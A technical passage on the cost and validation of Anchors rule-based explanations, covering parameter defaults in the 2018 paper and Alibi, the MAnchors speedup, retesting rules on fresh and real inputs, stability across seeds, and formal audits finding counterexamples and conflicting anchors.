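| Narrow the beam | Fewer candidates in later rounds, but sometimes harder comparisons | The search is more likely to keep an unnecessary predicate |

Raising ε is usually the best first step because it helps most when rules are nearly tied in precision, which is also when picking the wrong rule lowers precision the least. Raising δ hardly affects the comparisons.

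The paper and the software use different defaults. The Alibi figures come from three Seldon documentation pages: *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular module*, the corresponding page for text, and *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base*, which documents the search class that both explainers use.

| Setting | 2018 paper | Alibi explainers for tables and text | Alibi search class on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
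| Beam width B | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Tolerance ε | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Failure probability δ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Precision threshold τ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Inputs per rule and step | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Inputs for coverage | not stated | 10,000 | 10,000 |

"Anchors with default settings" could therefore mean a search with ten rules or with one. Calling the search class directly without setting a threshold leaves τ at 1, which makes the search much stricter.

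Alibi builds on the code that Ribeiro and colleagues published with their paper. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) report in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* that the default δ in that code is 0.1. It therefore already differed from the 0.05 in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper. The repository was last changed in July 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

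### Larger batches and parallel workers

Many classifiers label 1,000 inputs in one call almost as quickly as 100. Goerke and Lang use batches of 1,000 in their examples. In the first round of the loan search, batches of this size would cut the KL-LUCB steps from nine to two but raise the queries from 1,800 to 4,000, because the search can stop only at the end of a batch. The larger batches are worthwhile for a neural network on a local graphics card, but not for a service that charges per query.

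Alibi also has a parallel version for tables, which distributes the sampling over several processes but leaves the total number of queries about the same. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular_distributed* shows that each request covers one rule and goes to one process. A KL-LUCB step samples only two rules, so at most two processes work at the same time during the comparisons. The default of two is therefore sensible, and more processes help mainly when a wide beam has many rules to test.

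The parallel version also differs in two ways that a user might not expect. It starts with one input for the empty rule instead of 100, so a single mismatch is enough to reject it. It accepts the option to stop at the first anchor but never passes it to the search, so the option has no effect.

To keep many processors busy, the bandit algorithm has to sample many rules at once. Goerke and Lang suggest algorithms designed for batch sampling, such as BatchSAR. Racing, described earlier, is another option.

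### Repeated inputs and cheaper text

The loan classifier has only 16 possible inputs, so almost all of the 2,600 queries repeat earlier ones. Storing each label and reusing it would reduce the calls to the classifier to at most 16, without changing the explanation. The search code doesn't do this, but a user can add it to the function that calls the classifier, provided the classifier always gives the same label to the same input.

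This also helps with very short texts. Under the UNK sampler, an 11-word review, the average length in the restaurant data, has at most 2^11 = 2,048 versions. A 133-word review has so many that samples hardly ever repeat.

When a language model fills the gaps, producing the inputs can take longer than classifying them. Suppose a text has 20 words and the sampler hides about half of them. In parallel mode with Alibi's defaults, 100 samples share ten patterns of gaps, so the language model processes ten texts. In autoregressive mode, each of the 100 samples has its own pattern and needs about ten passes, one per gap, for a total of about 1,000 passes. Both modes use the same number of classifier queries.

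### Why published running times are hard to compare

Ribeiro and colleagues reported only that their explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Later papers give more precise times, but these can vary greatly with the classifier. On the census income data, Yu and colleagues found that the same method took an average of 0.18 seconds for boosted trees and 8.51 seconds for a random forest, about 47 times as long.

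Code quality matters about as much. Mor and colleagues needed almost two days to run the published Anchors code on 10,000 documents, or about 17 seconds per document. After they optimised it, the same job took a little over an hour. State and colleagues measured times of around 0.3 seconds for Anchors on census data. These fall between the two figures from Yu and colleagues, but the comparison is weak evidence of the implementations' relative efficiency.

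Query counts would be a better basis for comparison because they don't depend on the hardware. They still depend on B, ε, δ, τ and the perturbation distribution, so a paper would need to report these too.

### Reusing rules from earlier explanations

MAnchors, a method by Yu and colleagues, reduces the queries needed to explain many inputs. A normal search starts from the empty rule each time, even right after a search on a very similar input. MAnchors stores earlier inputs, each with a short rule from partway through its search. These rules have a precision of at least 0.8 instead of 0.95, so they are broad enough to be useful for other inputs.

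For a new input, the method works as follows.

1. Represent the input as a vector and find the most similar input in memory.
2. If the similarity is below 0.6, run an ordinary Anchors search and store its intermediate rule.
3. Otherwise, take the stored rule and replace each feature in it with the most similar feature of the new input. Yu and colleagues call this the horizontal transformation.
4. Draw a few samples and remove predicates that contribute little.
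5. Continue the usual search from this rule until it reaches τ. This is the vertical transformation.

For example, suppose the memory contains the sentence "This is the best movie that I've ever seen." with the rule "best", and the new sentence is "He was really nice today and helped me a lot." The method replaces "best" with "nice" and continues from there. For images, it matches superpixels by comparing their vector representations. For tables, it uses the absolute difference between two numbers. Taken literally, the published algorithm compares a stored value with every feature in the new row, so it could replace an age of 40 with a working week of 40 hours. The sampling in step 4 would then have to remove the mistake.

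A reused rule can also make the final anchor narrower than necessary. Suppose the memory contains the rule "high income and long employment" from the first loan applicant, with a precision of 0.80. A second applicant has a high income, a past default, a guarantor and long employment. The best anchor is "guarantor and long employment", with a coverage of 0.30, and an ordinary greedy search would find it. MAnchors would start from the stored rule and add "guarantor", giving a three-predicate rule with a coverage of 0.15. Step 4 probably wouldn't remove "high income", because without it the precision of the stored rule falls from 0.80 to 0.70.

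In the experiments, the method saved time on every model:

| Model and data | Anchors, seconds | MAnchors, seconds | Speedup | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, census income | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11 | 54% |
| Neural network, census income | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87 | 51% |
| Boosted trees, census income | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 46% |
| Random forest, film reviews | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69 | 32% |
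| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74 | 87% |
| YOLOv8, images | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92 | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, film reviews | 269.96 | 59.17 | 4.56 | 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B, news topics | 259.31 | 88.96 | 2.91 | 66% |

For the 2,100 film reviews in the Llama experiment, these averages add up to about 299 hours with Anchors and 34 with MAnchors. With MAnchors, average memory use rose only from 276.81 to 279.97 MB.

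The speedups on other models seem to be smaller mainly because the method saved fewer samples. For boosted trees, it used 46% fewer samples, which would give a speedup of 1.85 if sampling took all the time. The measured speedup is 1.76, so Yu and colleagues' explanation that sampling takes up less of the total time on these models seems to account for little of the difference. Their other explanation, that the memory starts empty and the first inputs need full searches, fits better. The method needs up to about 100 inputs per category to get past this phase, so it doesn't help someone who wants only one prediction explained.

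On the Llama reviews, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, which is within the margin of error, and the average rule grew from 4.34 to 5.39 predicates. Yu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the greatest speedup while keeping the change in coverage below 10% and the change in length below 25%. The increase in length is 24%, just under the limit. For Gemma on film reviews, coverage fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.13. Raising the similarity threshold reduces these losses, but more inputs then need a full search.

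Another drawback is that an explanation now depends on which inputs came before it. Two people with the same data could get different rules if the memory contained different examples at the time. An organisation that has to justify individual decisions should therefore fix the memory in advance or run a full search for any disputed case.

The experiments also used δ = 0.6. Yu and colleagues call this the default for Anchors, but it differs from the values in the 2018 paper and Alibi, and from the value Mor and colleagues give for the original code. At this setting, ten matches in a row are enough for the paper's test to accept a rule at τ = 0.95, and a rule with a precision of only 0.90 produces such a run 35% of the time. The comparison is fair because both methods used the same δ. But the speedup may well be smaller with a stricter δ, since MAnchors skips the early rounds but still has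 to test the final rule.

The paper's formula for the cost of an ordinary search is also of limited use. For n features, a final rule of k predicates and a time T per query, it is

O( k · n · log n · log(n/τ) · T )

The formula leaves out the gaps between the candidates' precisions, although KL-LUCB's theoretical bound depends on them. For the first round of the loan example, it would predict the same number of queries whether the search keeps one rule or three, but at ε = 0.1 keeping one takes 3,600 queries and keeping three takes 400. The formula also contains τ where one would expect δ, so the predicted number of queries falls slightly when the precision threshold rises.

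### Anchors for a whole dataset

Mor and colleagues wanted to find the words that most influence a text classifier across thousands of documents. They tested each word in each document as a one-word anchor and combined the results into a list of the top 20 words. In a dataset of toy reviews, "great" and "love" topped the list for spam.

They measured the quality of a list by removing its words from the documents and recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Their methods were up to 30 times faster with a very mild loss of quality, and they include several ways to save work:

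- Raising δ above 0.1 reduced the running time and improved the word lists in all but one of the tasks shown. Errors in single documents matter less when the result combines thousands of them.
- Choosing each replacement word from the language model's 50 best suggestions instead of 500 saved time and consistently improved quality.
- Skipping words that could no longer reach the top 20, even if every remaining occurrence were an anchor, cut the running time by 30% to 40%.
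- Lowering τ for words that had often been anchors before, to as little as 0.55, saved time but reduced quality the most.

The last shortcut has a weakness, since a word that has done well gets an easier test and is then more likely to do well again. The search was fastest with all the shortcuts combined, but the quality was usually somewhat lower. About 80% of the top words were the same as without the shortcuts.

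Yu and colleagues object that this approach doesn't speed up a single explanation, because it lowers the precision requirements and skips some inputs. They are right about skipping words, but a higher δ and fewer replacement words would also speed up a single search. However, a single explanation has no other documents to average out the errors. Someone explaining one decision could reasonably try 50 replacement words, but should be much more careful about raising δ.

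### Rules for language models

The number of queries matters especially for language models, because each answer is slow or expensive. One way to reduce it is to build rules from units larger than words. *RUBEN* (2026) uses whole documents to explain the output of a language model that receives retrieved documents in its prompt. Under each rule, the output always meets some condition, such as being malicious, whenever certain documents are present.

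With five documents there are only 32 combinations, so one could try them all. Checking the rule "documents 2 and 5 are present" takes eight prompts, since each of the other three can be present or absent. With 20 documents there are more than a million combinations, so sampling is again more practical.

Requiring the condition to hold always, instead of 95% of the time, also makes the search easier. If a prompt with documents 1, 2 and 3 fails to produce the output, that prompt rules out every rule that uses only those documents. And if a rule is valid, every longer rule that contains it is valid too, so removing documents one at a time leads to a rule that can't be shortened. These shortcuts don't work for anchors with a precision below 1. They also depend on the model giving the same answer every time, and *RUBEN* notes that randomness in the model can change the rules from one run to the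 next.

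## Testing an anchor after the search has returned it

Some of the queries saved during a search are best spent on checking its result. Alibi estimates a rule's precision from the same samples it used to find the rule. A user can test the rule more independently in six steps:

1. Check that the search reports success.
2. Retest the rule on a fixed number of fresh perturbed inputs.
3. Measure it on real inputs that neither the model nor the search has used.
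4. Repeat the search with other random seeds.
5. Change the perturbation distribution.
6. Look for anchors that predict another label for some of the same inputs.

The first three steps usually take fewer than a thousand queries. The later steps can require many more searches, so they are mainly worthwhile when someone will base a decision on the rule or show it to many readers.

### The success flag

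Alibi still returns a rule when its search fails. Seldon's code marks the failure only with a warning and the "success" flag, so users won't see it if their program prints only the rule. State and colleagues note that the original Anchors package also returns a rule for every instance. Its users should therefore compare the reported precision with τ.

According to Alibi's warning message, coarse bins are a possible cause, and using more bins may help but may not work for skewed features. If 96% of the people in a table have no capital gain, for example, all nine deciles are zero, and cutting at every 5% instead of every 10% only adds zeros. The user has to define categories by hand, such as "no gain" and "some gain". A wider beam is also worth trying, because the default greedy search may have missed a rule that passes.

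Even when Alibi returns a flag of True at τ = 0.95, the rule still needs a retest, because the test only requires a lower bound on precision above 0.90.

### Fresh samples

For the retest, draw 500 new perturbed inputs that satisfy the rule and count how many get the same label as the explained instance. Suppose 490 do, so p̂ is 0.98. With δ = 0.05, β is ln 20 = 2.996, and the lower KL bound is the smallest q for which

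KL(0.98, q) ≤ 2.996/500 = 0.00599

At q = 0.960 the divergence is 0.00634, which is slightly too large, and at q = 0.961 it is 0.00583. The bound is therefore about 0.96, so the rule passes at τ = 0.95. The function dlow_bernoulli in Seldon's Alibi library does this calculation from the observed precision and β/n. The user has to count the new matches separately, because Alibi's running total for each rule includes inputs inherited from shorter rules.

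With 500 inputs and δ = 0.05, the possible results are:

| Mismatches | Conclusion at τ = 0.95 | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | precision above 0.95 | keep the rule |
| 15 to 37 | undecided | report the lower bound, or test again on a larger new sample |
| 38 or more | precision below 0.95 | search again with a higher threshold |

The search may have compared hundreds of rules and kept this one partly because its samples happened to overstate its precision. The new samples are independent of the search, so the rule's chance of passing depends only on its true precision. The test also checks just one rule, once, with a sample size chosen in advance. The Chernoff bound covers this case, so there is no need to divide δ by the number of rules the search tried.

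In the loan example with a guarantor probability of 0.92, the rule "long employment" has a precision of 0.94, and Alibi's own test accepts it in about 35% of runs. In a test on 500 fresh inputs, the rule has 30 mismatches on average. It passes in fewer than one run in a thousand, and the result is undecided in about nine runs out of ten. With exactly 30 mismatches, the lower bound is 0.91, which is more accurate to report than "at least 0.95".

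Some good rules also don't pass the retest. A rule with a true precision of 0.98 passes about 92% of the time, but one with 0.97 passes less than half the time. If many rules end up undecided, the simplest change is to search at τ = 0.98 and keep 0.95 as the retest standard.

Repeating the search until a rule passes would bring back the problem that fresh samples avoid, because each attempt can add as much as δ to the risk of error. With up to five planned attempts, using δ = 0.01 for each keeps the total risk to at most 0.05. Similarly, 95% confidence that the bounds for 100 anchors all hold requires δ = 0.0005 for each test, which lowers the bound for 490 matches in 500 from 0.961 to 0.945.

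### Real inputs

The retest draws from the same perturbation distribution as the search, so it can't show whether the rule works on real cases. Testing that requires rows that played no part in training the classifier or building the perturbed inputs. Among the rows that satisfy the rule, the tester counts how often the classifier predicts the same label as for the explained instance. Precision only concerns the classifier's predictions, not the true outcomes, so a bank could use last month's applications before knowing who will repay.

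Even if every prediction matches, the lower bound at δ = 0.05 reaches 0.95 only after testing 59 rows that the rule covers. Finding that many takes about 206 rows for a rule with 28.6% coverage, the average for logistic regression on the lending data in the 2018 paper, and about 5,400 for a rule with 1.1% coverage, the average for the neural network on the reoffending data.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found that typical local explanations are accurate only in extremely small regions, which can shrink exponentially with the number of features, so checking them takes very many samples. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) includes theoretical support for this earlier result. For a very narrow anchor, a user may have to settle for the average precision of many anchors, which is what Ribeiro and colleagues measured.

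If a rule passes on fresh perturbed inputs but fails on real ones, the problem is usually the perturbation distribution. In the correlated loan table, the precision of "long employment" falls from 0.70 on pasted rows to 0.475 on real ones. The fix is to use a sampler that preserves the link between employment and guarantors, then run the search again.

A rule can also do well on real rows when it uses a feature that the classifier ignores, like the district in the earlier postcode example, so good results on real rows can't replace the retest.

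### Other seeds

A second search on the same instance may return a different rule. A simple way to measure this is to run the search ten times and calculate the Jaccard similarity of the sets of features the rules use. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), which introduced the competing method LORE, used this measure and reported that LORE was more stable than Anchors for every dataset and model tested. The comparison comes from LORE's developers, but Amoukou and Brunel, who developed another competing method, also describe Anchors as unstable.

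Another way to measure stability is to change the input slightly and see whether the explanation changes. *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) did this by adding small random noise when comparing methods on four public healthcare datasets. EBM and TabNet, two types of model that provide their own explanations, showed low sensitivity. Anchors, applied to a random forest, gave precise rules that covered fewer cases at stricter thresholds.

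Tests that add noise to the input are hard to interpret for Anchors. If someone's age is close to the edge of a bin, a small change can move it into the next bin and make a predicate in the rule false. The rule then has to change, however careful the search is. Repeated runs on the same instance, such as the ten in the LORE comparison, isolate the randomness of the method.

Training the model is another source of variation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), a study of a feature attribution method, separates variation due to training from variation due to the explainer by giving each its own seed. The same design works for Anchors. One experiment repeats the search with ten seeds on a fixed model, and a second retrains the model with ten seeds while keeping the search seed fixed. If the rules vary only in the second experiment, more samples or a wider beam won't help, because the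 models probably differ.

The search can return different rules for the same loan applicant. At τ = 0.75 with a beam width of 1, it returns "long employment and high income" in about half of the runs and "long employment and no past default" in the others. The two rules share one of three features, so their similarity is 1/3. With five runs of each, the average similarity over all pairs of runs is 0.63. Both rules have a precision of 0.80, so either would pass a retest at this threshold. But someone who sees only the first rule may conclude that past defaults don't matter. In this example, raising τ above 0.80 and widening the beam fixes the problem, because the search then returns "high income and no past default".

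When different seeds produce several rules, a user can retest each one, dividing δ by the number of rules, and keep the passing rule with the highest coverage. Comparing the rows the rules cover also helps, because a low Jaccard similarity between their features can overstate how much the rules disagree. For example, "husband" and "married and male" share no features but describe nearly the same people.

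A stable result may still be a poor one. At τ = 0.95, for example, the greedy search includes the unnecessary condition "long employment" in nearly every run.

### A different perturbation distribution

The version of this check that needs the least computation keeps the rule and retests it on 500 inputs from a second plausible distribution. "High income and no past default" has a precision of 1 under any distribution, because the classifier approves every applicant the rule covers. "Long employment" has a precision of 0.9625 when 95% of perturbed applicants have a guarantor, and 0.70 when 60% do.

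A large drop like this means that the rule relies on something that is nearly always true under the first distribution. Normally the user would add the missing condition to the rule. That is impossible here because the applicant has no guarantor, so the user should search again under the second distribution. A user who has a good reason to prefer the first one should at least state in the explanation the assumption that nearly everyone has a guarantor.

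Two audits from 2019 tested anchors on inputs very different from those the search uses. Both looked at every possible combination of feature values.

### Counting solutions for neural networks

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, studied binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. One can translate such a network into a logical formula and add the anchor and a description of the allowed inputs. Each solution of the combined formula is then an input that satisfies the anchor, and the precision is

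(solutions with the same label as the instance) / (all solutions)

Exact counting is too slow even for small networks, so Narodytska and colleagues used an approximate counter. Its formal guarantee is loose, since each count only has to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability 0.8. In practice the error is around 4%, and they found a similar error for the ratio of two counts.

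They trained one network on each of the three datasets from the 2018 paper, with about 25 neurons per layer, and computed anchors at τ = 0.95 for 300 random test inputs per dataset. The average precision that Anchors reported was above 0.99. The counted precision differed from it by these average amounts:

| Data | All feature combinations | Combinations near the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
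| Reoffending | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Census income | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On the census data, the average precision over all combinations was therefore only about 0.65.

These counts give every combination the same weight, whereas Anchors samples rows from a dataset. The rule "long employment", a valid anchor with its precision of 0.9625, shows how much this can matter. If all combinations count equally, each feature holds half of the time, and the precision becomes

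0.5 + 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.625

The gap is 0.34, the same as the average on the census data, although nothing went wrong in the search or the test. So a gap of this size doesn't refute a claim of 95% precision under the original distribution.

The second column is also less informative about typical inputs than its heading suggests. It includes every input that satisfies the anchor and differs from the instance in at most half of the remaining features. If the anchor leaves ten yes-or-no features free, 72% of these inputs differ from the instance in four or five of them. Rare combinations also still count as much as common ones.

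The audit does refute a stronger reading of anchors, that features outside the rule hardly matter whatever their values. Someone who applies a rule to an unusual case therefore can't rely on its reported precision.

### Searching for counterexamples in tree models

In the other audit, *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva trained boosted-tree models with 50 trees of depth 3 per class and translated each model into logical constraints. For each anchor, they used a solver to check whether any input satisfies the rule but gets a different label.

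One example uses a dataset of animals. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor for this prediction is "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset also satisfies this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. One exception doesn't show that the rule's precision is below 95%. If at least 20 animals satisfy the rule and the toad is the only exception, the precision among them is 95% or more.

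The table gives the average rule length and the share of explanations with at least one counterexample. A repaired rule has no counterexamples and no unnecessary features.

| Data | Instances | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME with a counterexample | Features per anchor | Features per repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
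| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending (Compas) | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These percentages don't measure precision, because the search for counterexamples uses no distribution. The solver reports an exception even if it is the only one among a billion combinations, or if it describes a person who couldn't exist. A counterexample refutes a claimed precision of exactly 1, but not a claim of 95%.

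LIME did better than Anchors on four of the five datasets, but the comparison favours LIME because fixing more features leaves less room for exceptions. Ignatiev and colleagues set LIME to select as many features as an exception-free rule needs, while Anchors determined the length of its own rules, which were usually shorter.

For users with access to the model, the repair procedure is probably more useful than the percentages. It starts with all the features of the instance and tries to drop those outside the anchor, one at a time. A feature stays out if the solver finds no counterexample without it. The procedure then does the same for the anchor's own features, which it tends to keep because it tries them last. For the pit viper, it gives "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail".

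Repairs took between 0.12 and 8.26 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. They make the rules longer. The longest are for the German credit data, where repaired rules average nine conditions instead of about two. For most readers, a short rule with a few known exceptions will be more useful, but in a legal dispute a rule without exceptions may be worth the extra length.

### Anchors that contradict each other

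Two anchors contradict each other when they predict different labels and some input satisfies both. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this possible but unlikely, because anchors have high precision and their method for picking a set of anchors favours rules with little overlap. If a conflict did occur, they would alert the user, suggest further investigation and perhaps recommend a higher precision threshold.

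In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) repeated the 2018 setup for tabular data and looked for such conflicts. They generated anchors for the whole validation set, using the same three datasets and four types of model. For every pair of rules with different labels, a solver checked whether an input could satisfy both. The last column below shows the average number of anchors that each anchor conflicts with, calculated as twice the number of conflicting pairs divided by the number of anchors.

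| Data and model | Test accuracy | Anchors | Conflicting pairs | Share of pairs with different labels | Conflicts per anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, boosted trees | 74.33% | 333 | 87 | 0.31% | 0.5 |
| Reoffending, random forest | 75.46% | 321 | 65 | 0.25% | 0.4 |
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 60.00% | 196 | 735 | 7.81% | 7.5 |
| Reoffending, neural network | 71.49% | 341 | 150 | 0.52% | 0.9 |
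| Lending, boosted trees | 82.89% | 260 | 384 | 2.47% | 3.0 |
| Lending, random forest | 83.60% | 278 | 207 | 1.18% | 1.5 |
| Lending, logistic regression | 83.51% | 50 | 54 | 9.38% | 2.2 |
| Lending, neural network | 82.54% | 159 | 66 | 1.07% | 0.8 |
| Census income, boosted trees | 84.26% | 565 | 3,195 | 4.03% | 11.3 |
| Census income, random forest | 85.60% | 558 | 2,534 | 3.27% | 9.1 |
| Census income, logistic regression | 82.98% | 378 | 2,788 | 7.86% | 14.8 |
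| Census income, neural network | 83.62% | 597 | 3,212 | 3.61% | 10.8 |

Conflicts occurred in all twelve cases. On the census data, the average anchor conflicts with about nine to fifteen others, even though the percentages look small.

These figures don't directly contradict the 2018 expectation, which was about real test cases and partly about a selected set of anchors. Siala and colleagues counted a pair if any allowed input, however improbable, could satisfy both rules. Their constraints exclude impossible values of a single feature, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30, but not unlikely combinations of features, such as a person recorded as both female and a husband. Some of the conflicts may therefore not apply to anyone in the data.

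Siala and colleagues conclude that the quality of anchors depends on how well the model predicts. This fits the reoffending data, where the more accurate a model is, the lower its conflict rate. It doesn't fit the lending data, where the neural network has both the lowest accuracy and the lowest conflict rate. I put more weight on the breadth of the rules. In the 2018 experiments, anchors for logistic regression had the highest coverage on every dataset, and broad rules have more opportunities to overlap.

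High precision limits these overlaps but doesn't prevent them. Suppose one anchor predicts approval, another predicts rejection, and each covers 1,000 inputs from the same perturbed set. They share 100 inputs, of which the classifier approves 50 and rejects 50. If both anchors match the classifier on all their other inputs, each has 50 exceptions and a precision of 0.95.

In general, every input that satisfies both rules is an exception to at least one of them. If both have a precision of at least τ under the same distribution, then

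P(both rules hold) ≤ (1 − τ) · (coverage of the first + coverage of the second)

At τ = 0.95, two rules with equal coverage and opposite predictions can share up to a tenth of their inputs. A narrow rule can also lie entirely inside a broad one with the opposite prediction. In the loan example with a guarantor probability of 0.95, "long employment" predicts approval with a precision of 0.9625. "Long employment, low income and no guarantor" predicts rejection with a precision of 1, and everyone it covers also satisfies the first rule.

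Conflicts are unavoidable if every input gets a valid anchor and some of those anchors have exceptions. An exception is an input that satisfies an anchor's rule but gets a different label. Its own anchor predicts that different label, so the input satisfies two rules with conflicting predictions. Only anchors with a precision of 1 are certain to avoid this.

Running Anchors on each exception from the test on real inputs is also a quick way to find conflicts for a single anchor. If the resulting rules are all similar, such as "no guarantor and low income", the exceptions have a common cause, and the explanation should mention it next to the original rule.

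The inequality can also be used to test rules on held-out rows. If two rules that predict different classes each cover 1,000 rows and share 150 of them, at least one has a precision below 0.95 on that data, because two rules that both reached 0.95 could have at most 100 exceptions between them. The rule with more exceptions among the shared rows is the first one to retest. The inequality sets no such limit for perturbed text or images, because each anchor's precision is measured on altered copies of a different original.

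When both rules pass, raising τ to 0.99 reduces the maximum overlap between rules of equal coverage from 10% to 2% of the inputs each rule covers. The new rules will usually be longer and cover fewer cases. For an actual applicant who satisfies two conflicting anchors, it is easier to query the classifier once and explain that prediction separately.
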